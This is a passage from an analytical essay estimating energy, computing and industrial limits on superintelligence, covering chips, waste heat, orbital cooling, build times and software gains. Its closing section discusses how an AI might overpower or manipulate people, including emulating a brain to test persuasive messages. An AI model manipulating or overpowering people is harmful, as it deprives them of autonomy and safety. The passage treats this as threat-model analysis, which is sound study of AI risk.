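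Forethought gets a smaller figure for AI, 1 to 3 × 10^15 watts, by multiplying AI's electricity use in early 2025 by 300,000. A ceiling of 10^16 watts for computing alone is therefore generous.

Forethought also estimates that better software could add about 12 orders of magnitude. That figure describes how much less computing a system might need to learn, and it rests largely on a comparison with human learning. It is not evidence that a simulation tracking every molecule could skip nearly all of them.

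### What the ceiling would pay for

At 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J, 10^16 watts would supply 3 × 10^35 FLOP/s. Doing one operation for each molecule in the air would take

10^44 / (3 × 10^35) ≈ 3 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten years.

Simulating the air would take far more than one operation per molecule, because near the ground each molecule hits another several billion times a second. Even at one operation per collision, simulating one second of the atmosphere would take tens of billions of years, longer than the universe has existed. Capturing all of the Sun's light, which Forethought considers as a later stage, would allow only about 100 operations per molecule per second. So a superintelligence would have to coarse-grain the air, however good its engineering.

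Carlsmith's central estimate for matching one brain's abilities was 10^15 FLOP/s, which comes to 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s for everyone alive. The table shows how much power several tasks would need at today's best rating, at about the limit for CMOS chips with 8-bit numbers, and at Forethought's ceiling.

| Task, in real time | At 10^13 FLOP/J | At 10^15 FLOP/J | At 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching one brain | 100 watts | 1 watt | 0.00003 watts |
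| Matching every living brain | 800 gigawatts | 8 gigawatts | 270 kilowatts |
| Emulating the electric currents in every living brain | 8 × 10^18 watts | 8 × 10^16 watts | 3 × 10^12 watts |
| One operation per air molecule per second | 10^31 watts | 10^29 watts | 3 × 10^24 watts |

Using today's chips to match the computing of every living brain would take nearly a quarter of the world's electricity, about 27 times what AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025. Countries could generate that much if they wanted to. If chips reached Forethought's ceiling on efficiency, the same computing would take about as much power as a fast car's engine produces.

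The 800-gigawatt estimate assumes that chips run at their rated peak. Chips that reach a third of that peak would need 2,400 gigawatts. Carlsmith's range for the signals in a brain is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, so the total could be a hundred times lower or higher. The estimate also excludes the energy for training the software and measuring the world, and it assumes that someone has written software efficient enough to do the work in the estimated number of operations.

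The chips would cost more than the electricity to run them. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 chip sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 800 gigawatts costs about $700 billion a year. If that ratio still holds, the chips would cost about $7 trillion a year.

### Simulating the Earth in full detail

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza calculated how much energy it would take to model the Earth without leaving anything out. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza, 2025) tests the idea that we live in a computer simulation, but its figures apply to any attempt to copy the planet. Vazza starts from the Bekenstein bound, which allows about 10^75 bits for the Earth's mass and radius. Writing that many bits at the Landauer limit takes about 2.5 × 10^52 joules, even at 2.7 kelvins,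 the temperature of empty space. That is comparable to turning a whole cluster of several hundred thousand stars into energy, and each time step would take about as much again.

Vazza then tries a version he calls low-resolution. Physicists have detected very energetic neutrinos, particles that can pass through the Earth, with wavelengths of about 10^-23 metres. He reasons that a simulation has to resolve that length to reproduce those detections. This reduces the information to 1.65 × 10^51 bits and the energy needed to write it to what the Sun gives off in two minutes.

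Running the simulation is much harder, because each time step can last only as long as light takes to cross 10^-23 metres. Vazza assumes the fastest computer that physics seems to allow, a black hole a few billionths of a metre across. Simulating one second would still take it between about 1 million and 100 million years. (He gives 14 million years for the faster case, but his figure in seconds comes to 1.3 million.)

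These "low-resolution" cells are about ten trillion times narrower than an atom. Simulations of proteins follow individual atoms in steps of about 10^-15 seconds. With steps of that length and the same number of bits, Vazza's black hole would run faster than real time instead of slower. Changing the level of detail matters even more. The one-kilometre grid of the atmosphere described earlier needs about 10^13 bits, and writing them at the Landauer limit at room temperature takes 3 × 10^-8 joules. That is 60 orders of magnitude less energy than the full-detail Earth needs.

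In earlier work, Vazza found that about 10^17 bits could describe how the large-scale pattern of galaxies develops, while a full description of the visible universe would take more than 10^124. He argues that an error-free simulation at every scale would still need nearly the full amount. This seems right, but forecasters don't need such a simulation.

In a commentary with the same title as Vazza's paper, *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Edge and Brown (2026) dispute what he proved. The related essay *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* objects that Bostrom's simulators would leave out most of the detail, as a video game draws a wall without simulating its molecules. A forecaster can leave out that detail too, so Vazza's calculation, though strong evidence against an exact copy of the Earth, has almost no bearing on a useful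 model of it.

### The claim that energy rules out superintelligence

Some researchers have used energy to argue that a superintelligence can't exist at all, at least on present hardware. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, multiply four numbers:

power = power of one brain × *f* × *G* × *s*

Here *f* is how many times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same thinking, *G* is the number of people the computer has to match, and *s* is the factor by which it has to surpass them. The calculation uses 12 watts for a brain and 8 billion people for *G*. It sets *s* at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

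The value of *f* comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail. Its simulation of 10 million neurons used 270 kilowatts and ran about 30,000 times slower than real life. Stiefel and Coggan scaled the power up to the 10^11 neurons they assume for a human brain, which gives 2.7 gigawatts, and corrected for the slow speed. Their *f* is 2.7 × 10^13, which is about four times too large because they divide 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts and get 9 × 10^8 instead of 2.25 × 10^8. The machine would need 7.8 × 10^24 watts, trillions of times the generating capacity of the United States. Surpassing just one person would take almost 10^15 watts.

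They expected people to object that a machine needn't copy neurons. They answer that equal intelligence requires equal computation, however the machine does it, and that clever shortcuts produce only narrow skills. They say the gap would remain even if leaving out biological detail saved a factor of a thousand.

Anders Sandberg had rejected this kind of reasoning seven years earlier. In 2015, the physicist Lawrence Krauss had argued that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, a trillion times what a brain uses, and that chips would take about 120 years to close the gap. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, replied that anyone who assumes a number of operations for the brain and converts it to energy can get any answer they like. A simplified neuron model, which may still reproduce the behaviour that matters, needs 13 operations per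 simulated millisecond, compared with 1,200 for the standard equations. Specialized chips can reduce energy use by another factor of 10 to 100.

Sandberg's main objection is that a machine may do the same task in a different way. A person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer takes well under a second and doesn't have to imitate the billions of neurons the person's brain runs during that hour. He concludes that the brain proves only that a system as efficient as a brain is possible. Other systems could need much more or much less energy for the same work.

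Sandberg also used the Landauer limit to bound how much computing a brain does. At body temperature, twenty watts can power at most about 10^22 bit erasures a second, so a brain can't be performing anywhere near the 10^43 irreversible operations a second that an emulation of single molecules would need. Most of those operations would reproduce the jostling of molecules, which happens in a brain without any computation.

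Putting other values into Stiefel and Coggan's formula shows how much the result depends on *f*. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain and 10^13 FLOP/J, a computer needs 100 watts to match a 12-watt brain, so *f* is about 8. The last row uses 50,000 people, in line with the groups of experts in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence.

| Assumption | *f* | People to match | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
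| Stiefel and Coggan, everyone | 2.7 × 10^13 | 8 billion | 7.8 × 10^24 watts |
| Stiefel and Coggan, one person | 2.7 × 10^13 | 1 | 9.7 × 10^14 watts |
| Carlsmith's central estimate, everyone | 8 | 8 billion | 2.4 × 10^12 watts |
| Carlsmith's central estimate, a large team | 8 | 50,000 | 1.5 × 10^7 watts |

The last figure is 15 megawatts, slightly less than JUPITER uses. Doing the team's work in a tenth of the time would take 150 megawatts, and using Carlsmith's high estimate of 10^17 FLOP/s per brain would raise that to 15 gigawatts. Present power grids could supply any of these amounts.

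Events since 2023 favour Sandberg. AI systems now outperform physics-based models on many weather forecasts, and in November 2026 they proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Yet all the world's AI data centres could draw only about one thirty-thousandth of the power that Stiefel and Coggan thought necessary to surpass a single person. Chips have also changed a great deal. The blog version of *Energetics of the brain and AI* appears with a 2015 estimate that all the world's computers together did about 10^20 operations a second. One 100-megawatt Rubin data centre is now rated at seven times that, though its 8-bit operations are simpler than most of those in the older estimate.

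Stiefel and Coggan could reply that these successes are still narrow and that no machine yet outperforms humanity as a whole. But their definition of intelligence already requires as much computation as a brain does, so a machine that reached the same results with less would not count as intelligent. Their figures do show that simulating people in fine biological detail, neuron by neuron, would take far too much energy on present hardware.

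### Waste heat

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, so the Earth's capacity to shed heat sets a separate limit on computing. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) argues that this heat will become the main obstacle to AI's growth in the coming decades. It distinguishes solar and wind power, which redirect energy that was already arriving, from nuclear and fossil fuels, which release energy that would have stayed stored.

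The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and has to radiate the same amount back into space. A body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so it needs to warm only slightly to radiate away a little extra. If nuclear plants added 10^16 watts, or 8 percent, the temperature would have to rise by about 2 percent. The Earth radiates as if it were at 255 kelvins, so this is a rise of about 5°C, not counting further warming from extra water vapour and melted ice.

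Present computing is nowhere near this. All human energy use adds about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with roughly 3 from the greenhouse gases and other pollution people have released. AI data centres add less than 0.0001. If governments allowed 1 watt per square metre of waste heat, nuclear power could supply 5 × 10^14 watts, which is about 25 times all the energy people use now but only a twentieth of the 10^16-watt ceiling. Zhu and Zhu warn that the climate might tip abruptly, but they don't estimate the threshold. Unless computing grows at least a thousandfold, its direct heat will be a problem only for rivers and cities near data centres, and computing will affect the global climate only through the fuels that power it.

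Solar panels can warm the Earth because they are darker than most land. Zhu and Zhu call solar power thermodynamically safe, which is mostly true at today's scale, but generating 10^16 watts with panels that convert a quarter of the light means intercepting 4 × 10^16 watts of sunlight. If the ground would have reflected a tenth of that light and the panels absorb it instead, the Earth gains 4 × 10^15 watts, or about 8 watts per square metre of its surface. This is more than twice the present effect of human emissions. Panels on the ocean, which is already dark, would add much less.

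### Cooling computers in orbit

Moving data centres into space would keep their heat off the Earth, but cooling them would be harder. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can only radiate it. At 300 kelvins, each square metre of a flat radiator gives off about 460 watts per side, or 920 from both sides. A one-gigawatt data centre would therefore need at least 1.1 square kilometres of radiators, and more if sunlight or warmth from the Earth fell on them. The International Space Station's main radiators get rid of about 70 kilowatts, some 14,000 times less than this data centre would produce.

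The solar panels would be larger still. Sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so panels that convert a quarter of it would cover about 3 square kilometres. Orbital computing is still possible, though cooling adds weight and plumbing. Raising the radiators' temperature from 300 to 400 kelvins would cut their area by about two-thirds, if the chips can stand the heat. At the 10^16-watt ceiling, radiators at 300 kelvins would cover 11 million square kilometres, more than the area of China.

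Zhu and Zhu add that a rocket launch heats the Earth, so an orbiting data centre has to run for some time before it makes up for that heat. A large methane-fuelled rocket releases about 5 × 10^8 joules from its fuel for each kilogram it puts into orbit. A data centre running at 50 watts per kilogram would take about four months to move as much heat off the planet as its launch released.

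## How long the hardware takes to build

A superintelligence would at first be limited to the chips, power stations and sensors that people have already built, and adding more takes months or years. A single project takes as long as its slowest chain of steps. Over longer periods, the rate at which hardware can be added depends on how fast the number of factories grows.

### Current lead times

The times below come from dates given by the builders and from the Semiconductor Industry Association (an American trade group), Epoch AI, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Most describe the situation around 2025.

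| Project | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| A finished AI chip | 3 to 6 months | Bare silicon wafer to packaged, tested chip |
| A gigawatt data centre | 1 to 3.6 years | Start of construction to one gigawatt |
| A large electrical transformer | About 2.5 years | Order to delivery |
| A chip factory | About 3.5 years | TSMC's first in Arizona, 2021 to 2024 |
| A typical US power plant | About 5 years | Request for a grid connection to first commercial power |
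| A constellation of 9,000 satellites | About 6.5 years | Starlink, from its first large launch in 2019 |
| A nuclear reactor | About 10 years | Vogtle 3 in Georgia, 2013 to 2023 |

For some of this hardware, most of the time is spent waiting. In 2012 the US Department of Energy reported that American factories delivered large transformers 5 to 12 months after an order. Transformers haven't become much harder to make since then, so most of the extra wait today is probably time spent behind other orders.

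Builders can avoid some delays. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in Memphis, 122 days after work began. It moved into an empty factory and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for grid power. But the site drew only about 150 megawatts at first, and xAI bought chips that existing factories could make.

### Steps that have to wait for each other

Suppose a company wants a gigawatt data centre and orders everything on the first day. The building takes 2 years, the transformers 2.5 years and the chips 6 months. Installing and testing the equipment then takes another 3 months. The first three jobs can go on at once, so the company waits 2.5 years for the transformers and 3 months for installation and testing, or 2.75 years in total. If the four jobs were done one after another, they would take 5.25 years.

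Using robots to put up the building in half the time would not make the opening any earlier, because the transformers would still arrive after 2.5 years. If the transformers arrived after one year instead, the building would become the slowest job and the total would be 2.25 years.

The chain is longer if the existing chip factories are full. Someone then has to build a factory (3.5 years), make the chips (6 months) and install them (3 months). Each step has to wait for the one before it, so the total is 4.25 years. A shortage of one part also lengthens the chain. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that a lack of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, was limiting how quickly AI could grow (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*).

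### Tenfold growth a year

People who expect far more computing power point to how fast it has grown so far. Genewein and colleagues get their tenfold yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying three trends from the past decade. Each year, chips do about 1.5 times as much per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third:

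1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10. The first two factors alone multiply physical computing by 3.75 a year, close to the fourfold growth they cite for the largest training runs.

The factor for algorithms is based partly on AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. The number of operations needed to match its accuracy has since fallen about threefold a year. Another estimate, for modern AI models, is sixfold, which would raise the combined yearly factor from 11.25 to 22.5. Genewein and colleagues warn that each factor is uncertain and that multiplying the factors also multiplies their errors.

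They also consider what would happen if spending stopped growing. Better chips and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At fourfold a year, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten.

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* examines several reasons to expect a slowdown, including a shortage of training data, and finds most of them unconvincing. It concludes that around 2030 companies could use gigawatts of power to train models with thousands of times the computation of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

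### Five more orders of magnitude

The Forethought note on physical limits left room for about five orders of magnitude more computing hardware on Earth. If the amount of hardware grows by a factor *g* each year, the number of years it takes is

years = log(10^5) / log(*g*)

At 2.5 times a year, this is 5/0.398, or about 12.6 years.

| Yearly growth | Years to reach 100,000 times as much |
|---|---|
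| 1.5 times | 28.4 |
| 2 times | 16.6 |
| 2.5 times | 12.6 |
| 3.75 times | 8.7 |
| 5 times | 7.2 |

The time needed also depends on when growth slows. If hardware grew 2.5-fold a year for four years and 1.5-fold a year after that, the whole increase would take about 23 years instead of 12.6.

Spending probably can't grow 2.5-fold a year for that long. The Next Web reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $44.9 billion on capital projects in one quarter, about twice as much as a year earlier, and expects to spend up to $205 billion in 2026. If that budget grew 2.5-fold a year, in seven years it would match the world economy's present annual output of roughly $120 trillion. Spending growth has to slow before then unless the economy starts to grow much faster.

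### The bitter lesson

Better software increases effective compute without new factories. It also determines how much extra hardware helps. The best-known argument about this is Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which describes a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first, but after a while the program stops improving. Eventually a simpler method that relies on search or learning overtakes it, because that method keeps getting better as computers get faster.

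His examples include chess, where a program that searched enormous numbers of moves beat the world champion in 1997. This dismayed researchers who had tried to teach computers how people understand the game. He found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. AI weather models now seem to fit it too, since they learn from past weather records and contain few or none of the physical equations for the atmosphere.

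Sutton's argument assumes that computation will keep getting cheaper. It explains why researchers should use extra computing power if they have it, but it isn't evidence that they will keep getting more. The weather models also needed decades of measurements, which faster computers could not have supplied.

### How far software could go

In the same note, Forethought estimates that better software could increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude. The estimate has two parts.

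The first part compares AI with a person. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 30 years (about 10^9 seconds) does 10^24 FLOP. In early 2025, before GPT-6 existed, the researchers assumed that training it would take 10^29 FLOP. If a FLOP were equally useful in both, the brain would need 100,000 times less computation to learn, so software could become more efficient by at least five orders of magnitude.

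The second part of the estimate is how much better a learning system could be than a brain. People spend little of their lives in concentrated study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them nothing new. The brain also had to evolve to fit inside a skull and run on the energy from food. Forethought puts the possible gain from removing such constraints at 4 to 12 orders of magnitude. Adding the five orders of magnitude from the first part gives a range of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

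Both parts are doubtful. A training run of 10^29 FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's, which Epoch AI estimated at 2 × 10^25. Epoch AI expects runs that large around 2030, but people were already using GPT-6 in September 2026, so it probably took much less computation than Forethought assumed. The gap between AI and the brain may therefore be smaller than five orders of magnitude.

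The second part is harder to check, because nobody has built a learning system that is far more efficient than a brain. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Forethought researcher James Tillman doubts an estimate of this kind that relies on Chinchilla scaling, a rule developed for language models that divides a fixed amount of computation between network size and training data. Applied to brains, the rule implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. A honeybee has roughly a million neurons, about 1/86,000 as many as a person, and a million years is about 33,000 times longer than 30 years, so the total computation is similar. It is hard to believe a bee's brain could learn everything a person knows, however long it had.

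Tillman also discusses algorithms that are worth using only at large scale, such as the network design behind today's language models. Researchers with only small computers may test such an algorithm and wrongly reject it. If the best remaining algorithms are of this kind, even very clever software can't find them without more hardware.

### Dettmers's case that scaling is nearly over

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, works on running AI models with less hardware. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he wrote that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left, a period that would end by December 2027.

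Dettmers begins with the movement of data inside a computer. A larger memory is slower because parts of it are farther from the processor. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but improve the fetching of numbers less. Dettmers says a chip maker could easily build a chip with far more arithmetic circuits, but the memory couldn't supply them with numbers fast enough.

He thinks the performance of graphics chips per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, he says, makers have relied on one-time improvements, such as faster memory, special circuits for multiplying matrices, and numbers with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. Better ways to connect chips within a rack could help until 2026 or 2027.

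Dettmers combines this with a rule that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. Suppose every step up in ability takes ten times as much computation. As long as chips also improve tenfold between steps, each step costs about the same. Once chips stop improving, each step costs ten times as much as the last, and after a few steps nobody can afford the next one. He thinks a superintelligence would face the same problem, because it couldn't do much to speed up the development, manufacture and testing of new memory.

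Dettmers seems right about the short numbers. By NVIDIA's ratings, going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers makes a Rubin chip almost nine times faster, and designers can't repeat that. But chips may still have room to improve, since Ho and colleagues estimated that ordinary chips could become hundreds of times more energy-efficient. Even if Dettmers is right that chips have stopped improving, the other two factors would together increase effective compute 7.5-fold a year (2.5 × 3) for as long as spending kept growing.

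### Fu's reply

Dan Fu leads the team that writes low-level chip software at Together AI, a company that rents out computing for AI. In the company's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), he answers that developers waste most of the capacity of the hardware they already have. Recent large training runs often reach only about 20 percent of the chips' rated speed, and trained models often run at below 10 percent when answering users. He adds that the models of 2025 were trained on older chips, so they did not yet show the effect of newer and much larger clusters.

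Fu is probably right that this capacity exists, but it is limited. Raising usage from 20 to 60 percent would triple the useful work, and training with 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones would double it again, for a sixfold gain in total. If effective compute has to grow tenfold a year, that would cover a little over nine months of growth. The gain could be larger for answering users, perhaps tenfold, which would cover a year.

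The two men debated their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* Both treat data movement as a real constraint, and Dettmers describes good use of existing hardware as an engineering problem that careful work can solve. They disagree mainly about whether the remaining gains are large enough to matter, which is a narrower dispute than their essays' titles suggest.

### A year later

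Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, which was above that trend and five points above the previous record. Five points is about four months of progress at that rate. A week later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2.

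Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's total physical computing capacity for AI had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This is slightly below the 3.75-fold a year implied by Genewein and colleagues' first two factors.

These figures are evidence against the plateau that Dettmers thought Google's Gemini models might signal in late 2025. But they fit his rule about resources, because capability rose by a roughly steady number of points a year while computing grew exponentially. The rule suggests that progress would slow if spending levelled off, and the data so far can't show how far better software would offset the slowdown. The figures also support Fu's expectation that models would improve as newer hardware came into use, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from using chips more fully.

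### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI systems did most AI research, software might improve much faster than threefold a year. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three loops in which better AI could lead to still better AI: software, chip design and chip production. Software has the shortest delays, because its slowest step is training a new model. Chip production has the longest, because it requires building new factories.

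Google DeepMind published some of the best evidence on the software loop in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Capability had risen at a steady rate on the lab's internal measure. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab credited to more computing and more investment in the organization.

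Seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. In an interview on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI systems now help the lab's scientists design, train and debug new models.

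Both statements may be true. A tool can do a large share of the work without increasing the rate of progress if each improvement is harder to find than the last. The situation may also have changed in seven weeks. The October report is the better evidence for now because it rests on measurements and the interview doesn't.

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is too weak to run away. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. A simple example shows what this means. Suppose AI becomes 10 percent better at research, and the loop has a fifth of the strength it needs. The first gain leads to a further gain of 2 percent, that one to 0.4 percent, and so on:

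10 + 2 + 0.4 + 0.08 + ... = 12.5 percent

Each round of the loop produces a smaller gain, and together these gains add a quarter to the original improvement. At full strength, each gain would produce another of the same size, and the loop would continue indefinitely.

Naam still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. His estimate describes the current loop, which needs people to steer 88 percent of its code changes. The loop could become much stronger if that share fell close to zero.

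### An economy of robots

Better software alone doesn't deliver electrical transformers or build chip factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that rapid physical growth would start after rapid progress in AI and be slower. In its account, AI would first direct human workers, and robots would do the work later.

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has estimated how fast such an economy could grow. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes that AI can do any mental work people do and can therefore control robots. It uses 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. Robots could staff them, so the economy could put its output into more factories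 and robots.

Binder finds that physical output could double about once a year with 2017 production methods, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Growth would start more slowly because few robots exist today. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. An economy that ran on solar power instead of fossil fuels would double about every two years with present technology.

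AI hardware has recently grown faster than this, by a factor of 2.5 or more each year. That is possible because AI companies have been taking a larger share of an existing economy's chips, builders and electricity. Once they have most of those, their hardware can grow only about as fast as the economy that supplies it.

### Solar panels that double in weeks

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder asks how much faster growth could be with better technology. He starts with energy because it takes longer to reproduce than anything else he examined. A system's energy payback time, *T*, is how long it takes to generate the energy used to make it. Even if all its output went into making more of the system, it would take at least 0.69*T* to double.

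Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate the energy used to build them, mainly because their makers design them to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder's panels last one year and consist of a very thin light-absorbing layer of perovskite crystals under a protective plastic film. The whole system, including batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, would take 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it, so it could double in size in about seven days.

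The factories that make the panels take energy to build too. In a fast-growing economy most factories are new and have produced little, so each panel has to repay a larger share of its factory. Binder accounts for this with a second number, *C*. If *g* is the growth rate per day, then

*g*(*T* + *gC*) = 1

With *T* = 10.4 days and *C* = 154 square days, the growth rate *g* is 0.054 per day, and the system doubles every 13 days. Including the time it takes to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Four versions of the design double in 9 to 23 days. Even if every stage of transport took 12 days, Binder's doubling times would be about a month or less.

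The design needs almost unlimited robot labour, which doesn't exist yet, and a kind of perovskite panel that manufacturers have not yet made at scale. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at around 100 terawatts, about five times the world's present energy use. However, iodine also occurs in seawater, and another design might avoid caesium. Binder adds that robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains, may limit growth more than energy does.

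### Estimates for particular machines

In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), Epoch AI calls for more work like Binder's, the only public example it could think of. It suggests choosing a specific technology, stating what AI can do, and then estimating the time or resources needed to build the technology. It notes that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful cases and that a full list of failures might look worse.

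The method suits claims about world models. One example is a fleet of satellites that watches the entire planet all the time at a resolution of 34 centimetres. This example assumes AI has already designed the satellites, each with a one-metre mirror and a 3.2-billion-pixel camera, which has as many pixels as the largest digital camera yet built for astronomy. Each camera would cover about 370 square kilometres, so the fleet would need about 1.4 million satellites.

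SpaceX launched about 3,000 Starlink satellites in 2025, and each lasts about five years, so that launch rate could sustain at most about 15,000 in orbit. Sustaining a fleet of 1.4 million would require launching 280,000 satellites a year, over 90 times as many. If the launch rate grew 2.5-fold a year, reaching that level would take about five years, and completing the fleet could take up to five more. Launching these satellites would also be harder because they would be much heavier than Starlink's.

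### Wrong parts and slow boats

The programmer George Hotz, whose company comma makes driver-assistance devices for cars, thinks such estimates leave out most of what makes building things slow. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), he lists suppliers who send the wrong part, components that fail after 20 minutes and chips that warp in the oven. He says a ship from China takes three weeks no matter who is in charge, and a chip takes three months to make even though people are barely involved, so smarter workers wouldn't speed it up.

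The first new chip takes at least three months to make, but the number of chips can still grow fast if the factory produces enough of them. Wheat also takes months to ripen, yet a farmer may harvest 30 grains for each one sown, which is about five doublings in a season.

Hotz's other examples are a bigger problem for Binder. Wrong parts and failures reduce a factory's output as well as delaying it. Binder's calculation includes a fixed delay at each stage of transport, but not returned shipments. His longest delay, 12 days, is also shorter than the voyage from China, although he expects the factories to be close together. AI could reduce some of these problems by checking designs and orders more carefully, but it could not remove the need to test a new machine and wait for it to break.

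How much automation matters depends on how much hardware someone wants. AI data centres could draw close to 1 percent of the world's electricity at the end of 2025. If their hardware grew 2.5-fold a year with no change in efficiency, they would use 30 percent after 3.7 years. To reach a 100,000-fold increase in total, the hardware would have to grow another 3,300-fold, and the world's electricity supply would have to grow with it.

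| Growth of the economy after the first 3.7 years | Total time for five orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| 3 percent a year, roughly the present rate | About 280 years |
| Doubling every year (Binder's automated economy) | About 15 years |
| Doubling every 16 days (Binder's solar design) | About 4 years |

The last row assumes that chip factories could also double every 16 days, and nobody has published a design for one that could.

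## Whether a dangerous AI needs such a model

Some people draw a reassuring conclusion from the limits on sensors, computing and hardware. A superintelligence can't model the world in detail, they argue, so it can't reliably overpower or manipulate people. The estimates support the first half of this argument, since no machine on Earth could track every molecule of air or forecast next year's storms. The second half follows only with the help of several premises that people rarely state:

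- Overpowering or manipulating people requires a detailed model of them and their surroundings.
- Every workable plan depends on events that nobody can predict.
- The system has to work out its whole plan in advance, with no chance to correct it.
- It has to predict well in absolute terms, so predicting better than its opponents isn't enough.
- If one way of reaching a goal is too hard to calculate, no other way exists.

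Claims on the other side can be just as sweeping. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the belief that AI systems would "know exactly what words to say to make us do what they want". A plan that needed this ability would face all the limits on predicting people, but a dangerous plan might need much less.

### What a capable agent has to know

An AI agent's world model, like a subway map, can leave out whatever its purpose doesn't require, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains. But an agent that succeeds at many long tasks does have to know some things accurately. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved this for a simplified world with a fixed list of possible states, all visible to the agent. They gave the agent goals made up of as many as *n* smaller goals. They called it competent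 if its chance of reaching each goal was at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can see which actions such an agent chooses can then work out the probability *P* that an action has a particular result, with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by offering the agent choices between two goals. For example, a robot might have to choose between opening a sticky door on more than 30 of its next 100 pushes and opening it on 30 or fewer. By changing the number 30 until the robot's choice switches, we can estimate how often a push opens the door.

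For an event that happens half the time, a perfect agent with goals of 51 steps must have learned the probability to within 0.1. With 5,001 steps, the maximum error falls to 0.01. But for an event that happens once in a thousand tries, the formula at 51 steps allows an error of 0.006, six times the true probability. So a very capable agent can still know almost nothing about how likely rare events are.

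Richens and colleagues see this as a limit on advanced AI. Where nobody can learn a good enough model, an agent has no guarantee of succeeding at long tasks, and it has to keep learning only as fast as the world responds. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to worlds the agent sees only in part. But the theorem concerns only the states that appear in the agent's goals, so the robot has to know how the door behaves but can ignore the molecules in the hinges.

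### Unpredictable people

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos in the brain could protect people from manipulation. A manipulator would like to predict how someone will respond to whatever that person sees or hears. If some responses are impossible to predict, even a superintelligence would find it harder to control a person precisely for long.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes the most ambitious method of persuasion that chaos in the brain would rule out. A system would emulate a person's brain, try many messages on the copy and send the person the one that worked best. Where the brain behaves chaotically, errors in the copy typically grow large in less than a second, so the copy stops behaving like the original. The best available models of people might then be rules of thumb, similar to those people already use on each other. AI Impacts therefore thinks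 the limit on persuasion may be fairly low. It suggests checking this against the most effective brainwashing ever achieved, but has not done so.

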